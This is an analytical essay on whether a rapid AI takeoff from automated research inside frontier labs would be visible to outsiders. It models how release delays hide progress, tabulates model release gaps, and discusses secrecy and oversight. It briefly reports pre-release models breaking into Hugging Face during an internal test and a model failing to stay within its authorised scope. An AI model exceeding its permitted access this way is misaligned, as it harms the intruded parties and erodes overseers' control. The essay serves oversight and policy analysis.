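# Whether a rapid AI takeoff would be visible from outside frontier labs

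## What would have to be seen, and by whom

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their researchers gather data, devise training methods, test them in small experiments and then train a large model on many specialised chips. The lab tests the model and then sells access to it. Until a few years ago people did nearly all of this work, but models now do a growing part of it, including writing and debugging experimental code, filtering training data and grading other models' answers. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do part or all of the work of improving AI systems, from assisting a programmer to running a laboratory with no people in it.

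A rapid takeoff is a period in which AI progress becomes several times faster within months or a few years. Automated research is the usual explanation of how one might start. Labs often use their newest models internally before selling them, so the speedup could begin out of public view. It is unclear whether anyone outside the labs would notice in time.

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of eleven weeks of work with internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR judged the company to be improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A doubling falls short of "several times faster". Outsiders have this estimate only because Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data.

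### The research loop

Suppose a lab builds a model that is better at programming and running experiments than the one before. The lab's researchers can use it to test more ideas each month. The ideas that succeed go into the next training run, which produces a still better research assistant. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of one step in this process. It is the report of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. An employee of a frontier lab described using internal AI tools to produce around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

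AI development becomes recursive self-improvement when, without any human involvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. "We are not there yet", Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, but added that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Automation alone gives only a one-time boost. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on returns to research. If doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, more than twice as much AI labour can work on the next doubling, so it arrives sooner. If efficiency less than doubles, each step takes longer than the last and progress slows. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives roughly even odds that software improvements alone would keep accelerating, but describes its numbers as very rough.

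Forethought, a research group, also compares the software loop with two slower ones. AI could design better chips, but fitting the new technology into factories and producing a new stock of chips would take many months. Or AI and robots could build more chip factories, which would take years. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and some software improvements take much less. The slower loops would be easier to see from outside, because better chips have to pass through companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and new factories need land, machinery and raw materials. The software loop needs the least contact with the outside world because it can run inside one company on chips it already has.

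The research speedup, *s*, is the number of months of progress, at the pace before automation, that a lab makes in one calendar month. At *s* = 3, a year of old-pace progress takes four months. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not the company ever releases it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as availability *exclusively* for the developing organisation. The release gap, *L*, is the time between a model's first internal use and its public release. For OpenAI's GPT-4 it was about six months, and at *s* = 3 a gap of that length would hide a year and a half of old-pace progress.

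### More AI work, faster research, better models

AI can do more of the research work without research moving faster, and research can move faster without producing more capable models. Public discussion tends to conflate these three changes.

Take the share of work first. Coding is only part of research, and the parts that AI leaves untouched set a limit on the whole. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If coding takes up half of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times faster. Even instantaneous coding would only double the speed. (The half is an assumption for illustration, and people may shift towards projects that need more code, which changes the sum.)

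Counts of code are hard to interpret as evidence of productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that a researcher's effective output has more than doubled. That condition is doubtful, and he notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Self-reported speed has a similar problem. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents put the median change in their speed at three times but the change in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

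Faster research need not produce much better models either. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep gains compounding and capability levels off. A lab can also get a better model by spending more on compute, meaning the computing capacity used to train, test and run models, while its research moves no faster. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, some critics of METR's work at Anthropic thought the company's gains seemed to come from spending on compute that was growing even faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. From outside, the same rise in test scores is consistent with both explanations.

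The labs do not always distinguish between these quantities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) usefully sorts the company's measurements into inputs, process and outputs, but it lists both lines of code changed and an index of model capability as outputs, even though the amount of code changed can grow without any rise in the index.

### What "visible" means

A takeoff counts as visible only if some evidence would look different if one were under way, and that evidence reaches someone who can judge it, early enough for them to act. Plenty of evidence about frontier labs is public, but most of it is little help in detecting a takeoff.

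To be evidence of a takeoff, news must be more likely with a takeoff than without one. Suppose an observer gives a takeoff a one in ten chance, or odds of 1 to 9. News that is four times as likely with a takeoff as without one raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. News that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged, however startling it sounds. An impressive new model may well be equally likely either way, since labs also released impressive models at the old pace.

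Disagreement about what to expect makes a takeoff harder to recognise. At the CSET workshop, participants who foresaw fast progress and participants who foresaw a plateau could each explain away the other side's evidence. If models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expect a plateau see a limit on general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress see poor software tools that somebody will soon fix. If AI takes over a rising share of research tasks, the two groups can likewise read this as compounding progress or as the easy tasks going first. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect an extreme acceleration in advance, or to rule one out, and this problem affects insiders as well.

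Then someone competent has to receive the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a great deal of evidence that its readers could not see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The public got a conclusion and a reason to trust it, but not the means to test it. Even with their access, METR's evaluators were not certain, and their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they received more detailed information.

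How early a warning must come depends on the intended response. A lab can stop a training run in a day, while a legislature may need a year to pass a law. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. Forethought allows about three months for training a new leading model, so such a warning can arrive after the lab has already trained the successor.

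### Four observers

Visibility also depends on who is looking. The public sees released models, published papers, news reports and company filings, but most people have no way to evaluate them. Journalists and independent researchers do some of that evaluation for them, using the same material.

Rival companies are much better judges. Their researchers know how much time and compute a given result should take, and they can compare a competitor's released model with their own unreleased ones. But a rival that recognises a takeoff has an obvious reason to speed up and little reason to tell anyone, so its discovery may not help the public.

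Governments can ask for information and sometimes compel it. Some CSET workshop participants with government experience praised labs' willingness to share information informally, and worried that strict legal duties would put lawyers in charge of the answers. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider intelligence collection for foreign labs outside their jurisdiction. A government may have to keep what it learns this way secret, so a takeoff could be visible to a few officials but not to the public.

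That leaves the lab's own staff, who are closest to the evidence but not ideal witnesses. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees credited the company's strongest internal model with making them up to twelve times faster. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into them and partly because a speedup for individual employees is not the same as a speedup for the company. Staff who do see something alarming may also have little legal protection if they talk about it. Most whistleblower protections centre on illegal conduct, as Toner and colleagues point out, and speeding up research is legal.

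### Could it happen in secret?

The CSET workshop report raises the possibility of enormous acceleration "in secret inside AI companies", with few visible effects until the new systems begin to operate outside them and suddenly have a very large impact. The participants, who came from frontier labs, government, academia and civil society, broadly agreed that explosive scenarios are possible but disagreed widely about how likely they are.

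Stix and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, explain why a lab might keep a powerful model to itself. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most expensive labour. A model that could multiply their output might be worth more to the lab for developing the next model than for selling to customers, and selling it would give competitors the same help. The company Safe Superintelligence has announced that it intends to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that it will very likely keep its earlier systems internal. They acknowledge that they have little evidence about what labs currently do, because labs publish so little about it.

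The opposing view is that a takeoff that changes the world would be visible outside the labs, because labs depend on others for money and electricity. Frontier research needs enormous amounts of compute, and the customers and investors who pay for it want something in return. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, describes how revenue pays for more compute, which keeps progress going. A lab that stopped selling its best models would give up the income that buys its chips. Large data centres and their power connections are hard to hide. Companies that want to sell shares must also tell buyers about material risks. Days before METR published, according to Hyperdimensional, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share offering that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

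How soon outsiders would notice a takeoff depends largely on how long a lab can keep the software loop going with the chips and cash it already has. If those last only a few weeks, suppliers, lenders and utilities will soon notice the lab coming back for more. If the lab can continue for a year or two, they may notice nothing unusual until most of the acceleration is over. Even if they do notice rising spending and electricity use, they could still not know whether the lab's research had accelerated, because a lab that is merely selling well also grows quickly and buys more chips and electricity.

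Toner and colleagues observe that systems able to automate AI research may still need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, before they can do much in other fields. This lag could give governments time to respond. But shops, hospitals and employment figures would show little change during the lag, so the extra time would only help people who had learned of the acceleration in some other way.

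Evidence can leave a lab through the models it releases, leaks, the papers its researchers publish or stop publishing, the chips and power it buys, economic data, and its voluntary or legally required disclosures.

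## How a release delay hides acceleration

A released model shows outsiders roughly what its maker could do some months earlier. When research moves at a steady pace, this delay hardly matters, because outsiders can estimate the progress made since then and account for it. As research accelerates, a delay of the same length hides more and more progress.

### The progress inside the gap

Measure a lab's internal capability in months of old-pace progress and call it *C*. Every calendar month *C* grows by *s*, the research speedup. If the release gap is *L* months, then at time *t* the public sees the level the lab had reached at *t* − *L*. The hidden part is whatever the lab has added since:

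hidden progress = *C*(*t*) − *C*(*t* − *L*) = ∫ *s*(*u*) d*u*, taken from *u* = *t* − *L* to *u* = *t*

If AI progress speeds up by a constant factor *s*, a release delay of *L* months hides *s* × *L* months of progress at the original pace. A three-month delay hides 3 months of progress when *s* = 1, 9 months when *s* = 3 and 30 months when *s* = 10.

In a takeoff, though, the speedup would rise. Suppose *s* starts at 1 and doubles every three months, so that *s*(*t*) = 2^(*t*/3). For a three-month gap, the integral is about 2.16 × *s*(*t*). After half a year, *s* is 4 and the lab has made about 13 months of progress since the acceleration began. Outsiders have seen a little over 4 of those months, and about 8.7 are hidden. After a year, *s* is 16 and the hidden part is about 35 months.

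### The pace that outsiders see

People who follow AI tend to watch how fast models improve. That pace is the rate of change of *C*(*t* − *L*), and the gap itself may be changing:

visible pace = *s*(*t* − *L*) × (1 − d*L*/d*t*)

The term d*L*/d*t* is how many months the gap grows each month. If a lab's pace has doubled but its gap grows by half a month each month, the visible pace is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the lab appears not to have sped up.

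To hide the acceleration completely, the lab has to start lengthening its release delay just as the first of its faster work comes due for release. Suppose the delay is three months when the pace doubles, starts to lengthen three months later, and reaches nine months after another year. Over those 15 months, outsiders have seen 15 months of progress at the old pace, while the lab has made 30. If the lab instead starts lengthening the delay on the day its research speeds up, it looks slower than before for the first six months.

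The formula also produces false alarms. A lab that shortens its gap by half a month each month looks one and a half times as fast, even if its research hasn't sped up. It can't do this for long, since a three-month gap runs out after six months. But outsiders would have to know when each model first went into use internally to tell whether a lab's research is faster or it is just releasing models sooner.

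### When an alarm would go off

Even visible acceleration takes time to stand out from ordinary variation. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Take 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, as the old pace. Assume that the index tracks progress in a straight line, and that released models must score 4 points above the old trend before anyone can rule out noise. (The 4 is an assumption for the sake of the example. What the index has actually shown is a separate matter.)

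If the lab's pace doubles with a three-month release delay, outsiders see no change for the first three months. The excess over the old trend then grows by 1.25 points a month and reaches 4 points after another 3.2 months. This triggers the alarm about 6 months after the speedup, when the lab has made as much progress as it would have made in about 12 months at its old pace. In general, the wait is *L* + 4 / (1.25 × (*s* − 1)) months, where *L* is the delay in months and *s* is the new pace as a multiple of the old one.

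| Research speedup *s* | Months until the alarm | Old-pace months of progress by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 33.6 |

A doubling is close to the best case for an outside observer. A milder speedup takes longer to distinguish from noise, and a stronger one produces more progress during the three-month release delay. Without the delay, an observer would detect a tenfold speedup after about eleven days, when the lab had made less than four months of progress instead of nearly 34. Ending the delay would therefore help most with large speedups, which are the ones people worry about most.

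### Releases come in steps

The calculation above treats releases as a continuous stream. Suppose instead that the lab releases a model every four months. Its best public model is three months behind on release day and seven months behind just before the next release. If the pace doubles, the hidden progress ranges from 6 to 14 months' worth at the old pace. The alarm can go off only on a release day, so it comes between 6 and 10 months after the doubling, when the lab has made 12 to 20 months of progress. A cautious observer might also wait for a second release to check that the first wasn't an unusually good model.

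In March 2025, Forethought put the interval between frontier models at one to two years. Labs now release models much more often, which helps outsiders track progress if those releases are close to the best models the labs have.

### Training runs slow the loop and add to the delay

A lab settles much of a model's design before a training run begins. If the run takes three months and the release gap is another three, a newly released model reflects research about six months old. At *s* = 3, the lab's finished models are 9 months of progress ahead of what the public has, and its research is 18 months ahead. But Forethought thinks a lab could implement and test certain post-training enhancements (changes made after the main run) in a day.

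Waiting for training also slows the acceleration itself, because a better method does little for AI researchers until a model has been trained with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much. It uses a standard economic model of technological progress and assumes that AI already does all of the research. On its middle estimates, without retraining, the efficiency of AI software must double about five times before the pace of improvement doubles. With retraining, it must double about six times. The lab uses the extra doubling to train an equally good model with half the compute, and so in half the time, which keeps training runs from delaying everything else. Acceleration then takes only about 20 percent longer.

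This assumes that labs shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which software efficiency doubles every month (about ten times the pace of early 2025) while training still takes 100 days. In one version, the takeoff lasts about 5 months if improvements take effect instantly, about 16 months if they require retraining, and about 10 months if they require retraining but runs start at 30 days instead of 100. Forethought concludes that a takeoff in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. In these models, a takeoff ends when capability becomes infinite, so the durations are more useful for comparing scenarios than for predicting dates.

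A speedup that doubles every three months is only a little faster than Forethought's middle estimate for a lab *already* working at ten times the old pace. If software already doubles every month, five doublings at an accelerating rate take about 3.6 months, and six take about 4.3. At the old pace, the same feedback would take about three years to double the speed of research. Something else would have to raise *s* at first, most likely AI taking over work that people had been doing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that this effect could be large. Once a lab's AI systems could achieve as much without its researchers as the researchers could without AI, the two together might achieve perhaps ten times as much as the researchers alone.

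The same essay gives reasons to expect a slower start. Today's models learn a technique from vast numbers of human-written tutorials and code examples, which don't exist for a technique that AI has just invented. Labs also use human experts to improve their training data, which stops working once the models need to surpass those experts. Forethought expects both problems to slow the early stages but not to stop progress from accelerating, because each new step would be slowed by about as much as the last. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, is more doubtful. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he said that AI first needs data to master the research process, so the shortage would definitely slow an intelligence explosion.

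How much outsiders see of a takeoff before it ends depends on how long it lasts. With a three-month release delay, they would see models from most of a 16-month takeoff but nothing from a three-month one until it was over. Even in the longer takeoff, they would not see models from the last and fastest part before it ended.

### A limit on the total gain

If research speeds up by a constant factor *s*, a release delay of *L* months hides *s* × *L* months of progress at the old pace. That product grows without limit as *s* rises, but software can improve only so much. If only *G* months of old-pace progress remain before software reaches its limits, the delay can hide at most *G* months of progress.

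Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold, before reaching physical limits. About five of these would make AI training as efficient as human learning, and the other seven would go beyond it. These gains are measured in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 12 orders of magnitude equal about 12 years of progress at the recent pace, or *G* = 144 months. Forethought also thinks progress could conceivably become 100 times as fast as it has recently been, with effective compute doubling every day or so. At that speed, all 144 months of progress would take about six weeks, less than half of a three-month gap.

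The figure of 12 is unreliable. Forethought attaches very wide uncertainty to it, and in the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one author accepted that the analysis should have used a much wider range for the limits of software, with more weight on dramatic outcomes.

A low limit means that less progress can be hidden, but it does not make a takeoff easier to catch. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software takeoff slows after about three orders of magnitude, or 36 months of progress at the old pace. At *s* = 10 this would take 3.6 months. With a three-month gap, outsiders would have seen about 6 of the 36 months of progress when the takeoff slowed. They would see the rest over the next three months, and might think the acceleration was just starting when it had already finished.

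### The public lag in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeoff at a fictional company called OpenBrain. The scenario isn't evidence of how real labs behave, but it gives dates and speeds for each stage, so the formulas can be applied to it.

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, releases its first research-oriented model, Agent-1, in early 2026. By January 2027, its successor, Agent-2, can triple the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain does not release it, officially because of its dangers but also to focus on internal research. Agent-3 follows in March, but the public gets no version of it until July, when OpenBrain releases the cheaper, less capable Agent-3-mini. By then, rival companies' new models are approaching what OpenBrain had in January.

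The scenario's multipliers apply only to algorithms, which account for about half of normal progress. The other half comes from growing compute, which continues at its usual rate. A tenfold multiplier therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast. (By the same rule, a lab that merely doubled its algorithmic progress would have an *s* of 1.5, and the index alarm would take nine months instead of six.)

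OpenBrain's multiplier is 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. If each figure holds until the next, the company makes 22 months of algorithmic progress between the arrival of Agent-3 and the release of Agent-3-mini, or about a year of overall progress. By the start of October, the total since March is 107 months, or roughly four and a half years of overall progress, but the best OpenBrain model available to the public is still a reduced version of the one from March.

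Part of the lag in the scenario is routine. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that a few months often pass between internal results and a release, partly for safety testing. The rest is deliberate, because OpenBrain treats its models' skill at AI research as a reason to tell the public less. AI research is what the models do best, so public understanding keeps falling further behind. In the formula for visible pace, the gap lengthens as *s* rises. The scenario also removes most of the delay from training. OpenBrain comes to prefer near-continuous updates to giant new runs, and Agent-4, its model of September 2027, takes about three weeks to train. This largely meets Forethought's condition for a takeoff in under ten months, which is that training runs get shorter.

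In July 2025, a note added to *AI 2027* moved its median forecast for a superhuman AI programmer back by a year and a half. *AI 2027* had allowed from the start that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster. A slower takeoff would still leave outsiders far behind. If OpenBrain's multiplier stayed at 4 for the four months before Agent-3-mini came out, the gap would be 16 months of algorithmic progress instead of 22.

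The public learns of Agent-4 through a leak rather than a release. In October, about a month after the model appears, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo about it.

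## How long AI models stay inside before release

Labs seldom say when their staff began using a model, so outsiders usually know only its launch date. The exceptions tend to be models that worried their developers, won a competition or caused an accident. The known gaps between internal use and release are therefore few and probably not typical.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's abilities, tests and risks, training finished in August 2022. OpenAI launched the model about seven months later, on 14 March 2023, and said it had spent six months of that time making the model safer. Some people had been unknowingly using GPT-4 since February through a preview of Microsoft's Bing search engine.

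In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The company said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical skill for several months. GPT-5, a different model, came out less than three weeks later. Anyone who judged the mathematical skill of OpenAI's models by its newest product would have underestimated it.

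Claude Mythos Preview is the best-dated case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives 24 February 2026 as the day an early version became available for internal use, after a 24-hour safety review, the company's first of that kind. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but limited access to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In August, MacRumors (2026) still described Mythos as limited to select companies.

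Mythos Preview also improved on earlier models by more than expected from the previous trend. Anthropic attributed this to factors other than AI speeding up its research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. For six weeks, people who tracked only released models could not have known about the jump.

OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra internally for at least 27 days before release, but there is no public date for when internal use began. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described an upcoming model whose latest internal evaluations showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI opened the model, GPT-6 Astra, to some organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. The internal deployment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains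 the controls on staff use but not when that use began.

Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed it as a model the company was holding back. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reported that the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol had been released, and that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol became available to paying users and developers on the day they were announced. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November.

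Two other OpenAI models are publicly known only through what they did before release. In July 2026, during an internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a "more capable pre-release model" broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. MacRumors notes that the pre-release model was not Astra. In October, OpenAI published mathematics manuscripts produced by another unreleased model.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the lab | Announcement | General availability | Source |
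|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023, for subscribers | OpenAI's GPT-4 system card |
| Olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | Ruled out for several months | OpenAI's announcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use from 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None; selected partners only | Anthropic |
| Unnamed pre-release model | Internal test in July 2026 | None under a product name | Unknown | MacRumors |
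| GPT-6 Astra | Internal evaluation by early August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | Days after 3 September 2026, for paying users | OpenAI; OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests by September 2026 | None; press report in September 2026 | Held back as of 18 November 2026 | Reuters; OpenAI |
| Mathematics model | By October 2026 | October 2026, through its manuscripts | None at that time | OpenAI's announcement |
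| GPT-6.2 Astra | Before release, date unknown | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026, for paying users | OpenAI; Webtekno |

Only GPT-4 and Mythos Preview have both a usable starting date and a launch date, and their starting dates mark different events.

### Why one number is not enough

Internal use has no single starting point. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In the research stage, it trains, tests and uses models inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. During internal deployment, its employees use them for practical work. Astra also went through a period of restricted deployment before staff more widely could use it as a coding agent. A model might contribute to research at any of these points, so measuring the gap before release from the start of wide staff use could leave out weeks of useful work.

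The model also changes during training, and labs save versions of it called checkpoints or snapshots. Anthropic's staff received an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, while most of the test results in the system card come from the final snapshot. The six-week figure counts from when employees first had any version of Mythos Preview, so it overstates how long the finished model stayed inside. But labs don't stop development when they launch a model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before the first version came out.

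Some people also get access earlier than others. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their results in the risk assessment it published with the announcement, so the gap was shorter for those testers than for the public. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in stages. Paying users could choose GPT-6.2 Sol in OpenAI's work and coding products at launch, but a version made for ordinary chat began to reach them only on 23 November. The Russian-language report *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026) said OpenAI had given no date for users of its Free and Go plans.

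Even when the public has access to a model, it may get a weaker version. OpenAI's published cybersecurity results for Astra reflect the access that vetted defenders get through its Daybreak Blue programme, not the default settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model, with extra safeguards on Fable, the general-use version, that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

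Such blocks matter less for spotting a takeoff than for judging the danger of an attack, since an outsider can still test how well Fable writes code or solves problems. OpenAI's safeguards interfere more with spotting a takeoff. The company warned that its checks on Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Automated research consists largely of long tasks, so an evaluator using the public product could underestimate what the same model does for OpenAI's own staff. However, monitoring of the staff's use can also stop a task.

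If a lab never releases a model, the gap as defined so far never ends, but outsiders' ignorance ends once they can use something equally good. A more useful measure in such cases is the time between a lab first having a level of capability and the public getting it from any model. Anthropic released the model behind Fable 5.1 on 1 September and called it its most capable. By that description, and leaving aside the blocked fields, the public had caught up with Mythos Preview within 27 weeks of its first internal use. This may have happened sooner, since Anthropic had already released earlier models of the same class in two forms.

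The same method gives a rough figure for the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable, the public waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than OpenAI had planned, depending on the intended release date in October, so the cancellation caused only a modest delay. This figure doesn't measure how long OpenAI had already been using GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

Unreleased models can also be the first to cross a capability threshold. OpenAI rates models on capabilities that include improving AI, and "High" is the lower of its two warning levels. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI is deploying *externally* at the High level for AI self-improvement. The wording leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier.

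### Testing, restricted access and commercial choice

A safety delay does not always increase the lab's lead over the public. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it tightened security. Fortune (2026) quoted the explanation that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused". The pause delayed the launch, but it also stopped the affected models from improving, so the lab did not get much further ahead.

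When a lab spends weeks testing a working model while employees use it for research, its lead can grow every day. The six weeks before the announcement of Mythos Preview were mostly this kind of delay, since they included widespread internal use. Astra's delay combined this kind with a pause in development. OpenAI wrote that it had held up "parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks, which doesn't show how long the model was paused and how long it was already useful.

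Outside reporting sometimes shows whether a company's policy required a delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, required the company to slow work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release. But Anthropic said its equivalent policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. It chose to do so largely because of the model's cyber skills, and so that defenders could use them first.

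Restricted access can last much longer than testing. At launch, OpenAI's rollout of Astra resembled Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, and Semafor compared the two. OpenAI withheld Astra's general abilities from paying users for only days, but it restricted the most advanced cybersecurity work for longer, reserving it at first for a small group of testers. Fortune reported that the group included the US government and companies in a trusted-access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Anthropic restricted the whole Mythos Preview model, so an independent researcher could not buy access to test how good it was at AI research.

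Commercial choices also affect who gets a model and when. A lab may decide that a research prototype such as the olympiad model is not worth turning into a product, or offer a new model only to paying customers. A delay for free users hardly affects whether outsiders could detect a takeoff, because anyone who seriously wants to test the model can buy a subscription. Employees' earlier access matters more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that many of the company's staff were already using GPT-6.2 Sol as their default model when it was introduced.

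These causes overlap. The public reasons for holding back Mythos Preview, Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra all concern safety and are plausible, but outsiders cannot check whether the labs also held them back to keep a useful research tool from competitors.

### Is the gap widening?

Toner and colleagues thought that faster research might widen the gap between the best public systems and those inside AI companies, though they did not measure this. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its new safety requirements slow its releases. Labs must now also pass more reviews before launching a model with strong cyber skills, which every new generation is likely to have.

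The dates do not show the gap between training and release widening. GPT-4 was released about seven months after its training ended. Mythos Preview reached its first partners six weeks after an early version went into internal use, and the gap would be even shorter if counted from the end of training, as GPT-4's is. A six-week gap would hide as much progress as GPT-4's seven months only if research had become about five times as fast. On the capability measure, publicly available models matched Mythos Preview within 27 weeks, slightly less than GPT-4's seven months.

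Withholding a model is not new either. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its maker did not at first release for public use at all. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published it in stages, with the full version arriving only in November. That nine-month delay is longer than any completed one in the table. (The claim about Mythos works only for models that a lab launches under a name. The olympiad model was also unavailable to the public when OpenAI announced it.)

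Frequent launches are weak evidence that models now spend less time inside labs before release. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, but a lab could release models that often even if each one were six months old at launch.

There is no established trend in either direction. The sample has only two usable starting dates, from different companies and more than three years apart, and the 27 days for Astra are a minimum. The sample is also skewed, because labs explain newsworthy delays, while an ordinary model that spends three months inside and is then released without trouble goes unrecorded. The change in 2026 was that outsiders learned of several models they could not use. Labs may have been withholding more models, or accidents and safety announcements may have exposed a practice that was already common.

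### The lag of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it. A closed model stays on its maker's computers, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

The lag between open-weight and closed models is measured between released models, so it leaves out the time a closed model spends inside its lab and understates the distance between the public and the frontier. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed model that came out three months ago, and the closed model had spent three months inside its lab before launch. The measured lag is three months, but the open-weight model is six months behind what the lab had internally.

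The measured lag can even shrink because closed labs wait longer to release their models. If the closed lab in the example starts holding its models for six months instead of three, and the open-weight developer stays six months behind the lab's internal work, the two will release equally good models at the same time. The measured lag falls from three months to zero, so the open-weight developer appears to have caught up, even though it is as far behind the lab's internal work as before.

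Part of the open-weight lag may also depend on what closed labs release. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and OpenAI said it had strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation in GPT-6.2. A developer that relies on distillation has to wait until the stronger model is available. If a closed lab delays its launch, the distilled model also comes later, and the measured lag between the two releases may not change.

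## Whether a company could keep a research speedup secret

A company can withhold a model and still tell the public about it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Hiding a research speedup is harder, because the company's own researchers would notice it, and its investors and suppliers might too. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, argues that a company could still keep one secret. It predicts that AI systems will dramatically accelerate AI research within a few years and then surpass people in every interesting field, which it calls an intelligence explosion. The essay considers a secret one "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning", and warns that its argument may not meet readers' standards of rigour.

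### Motives for secrecy

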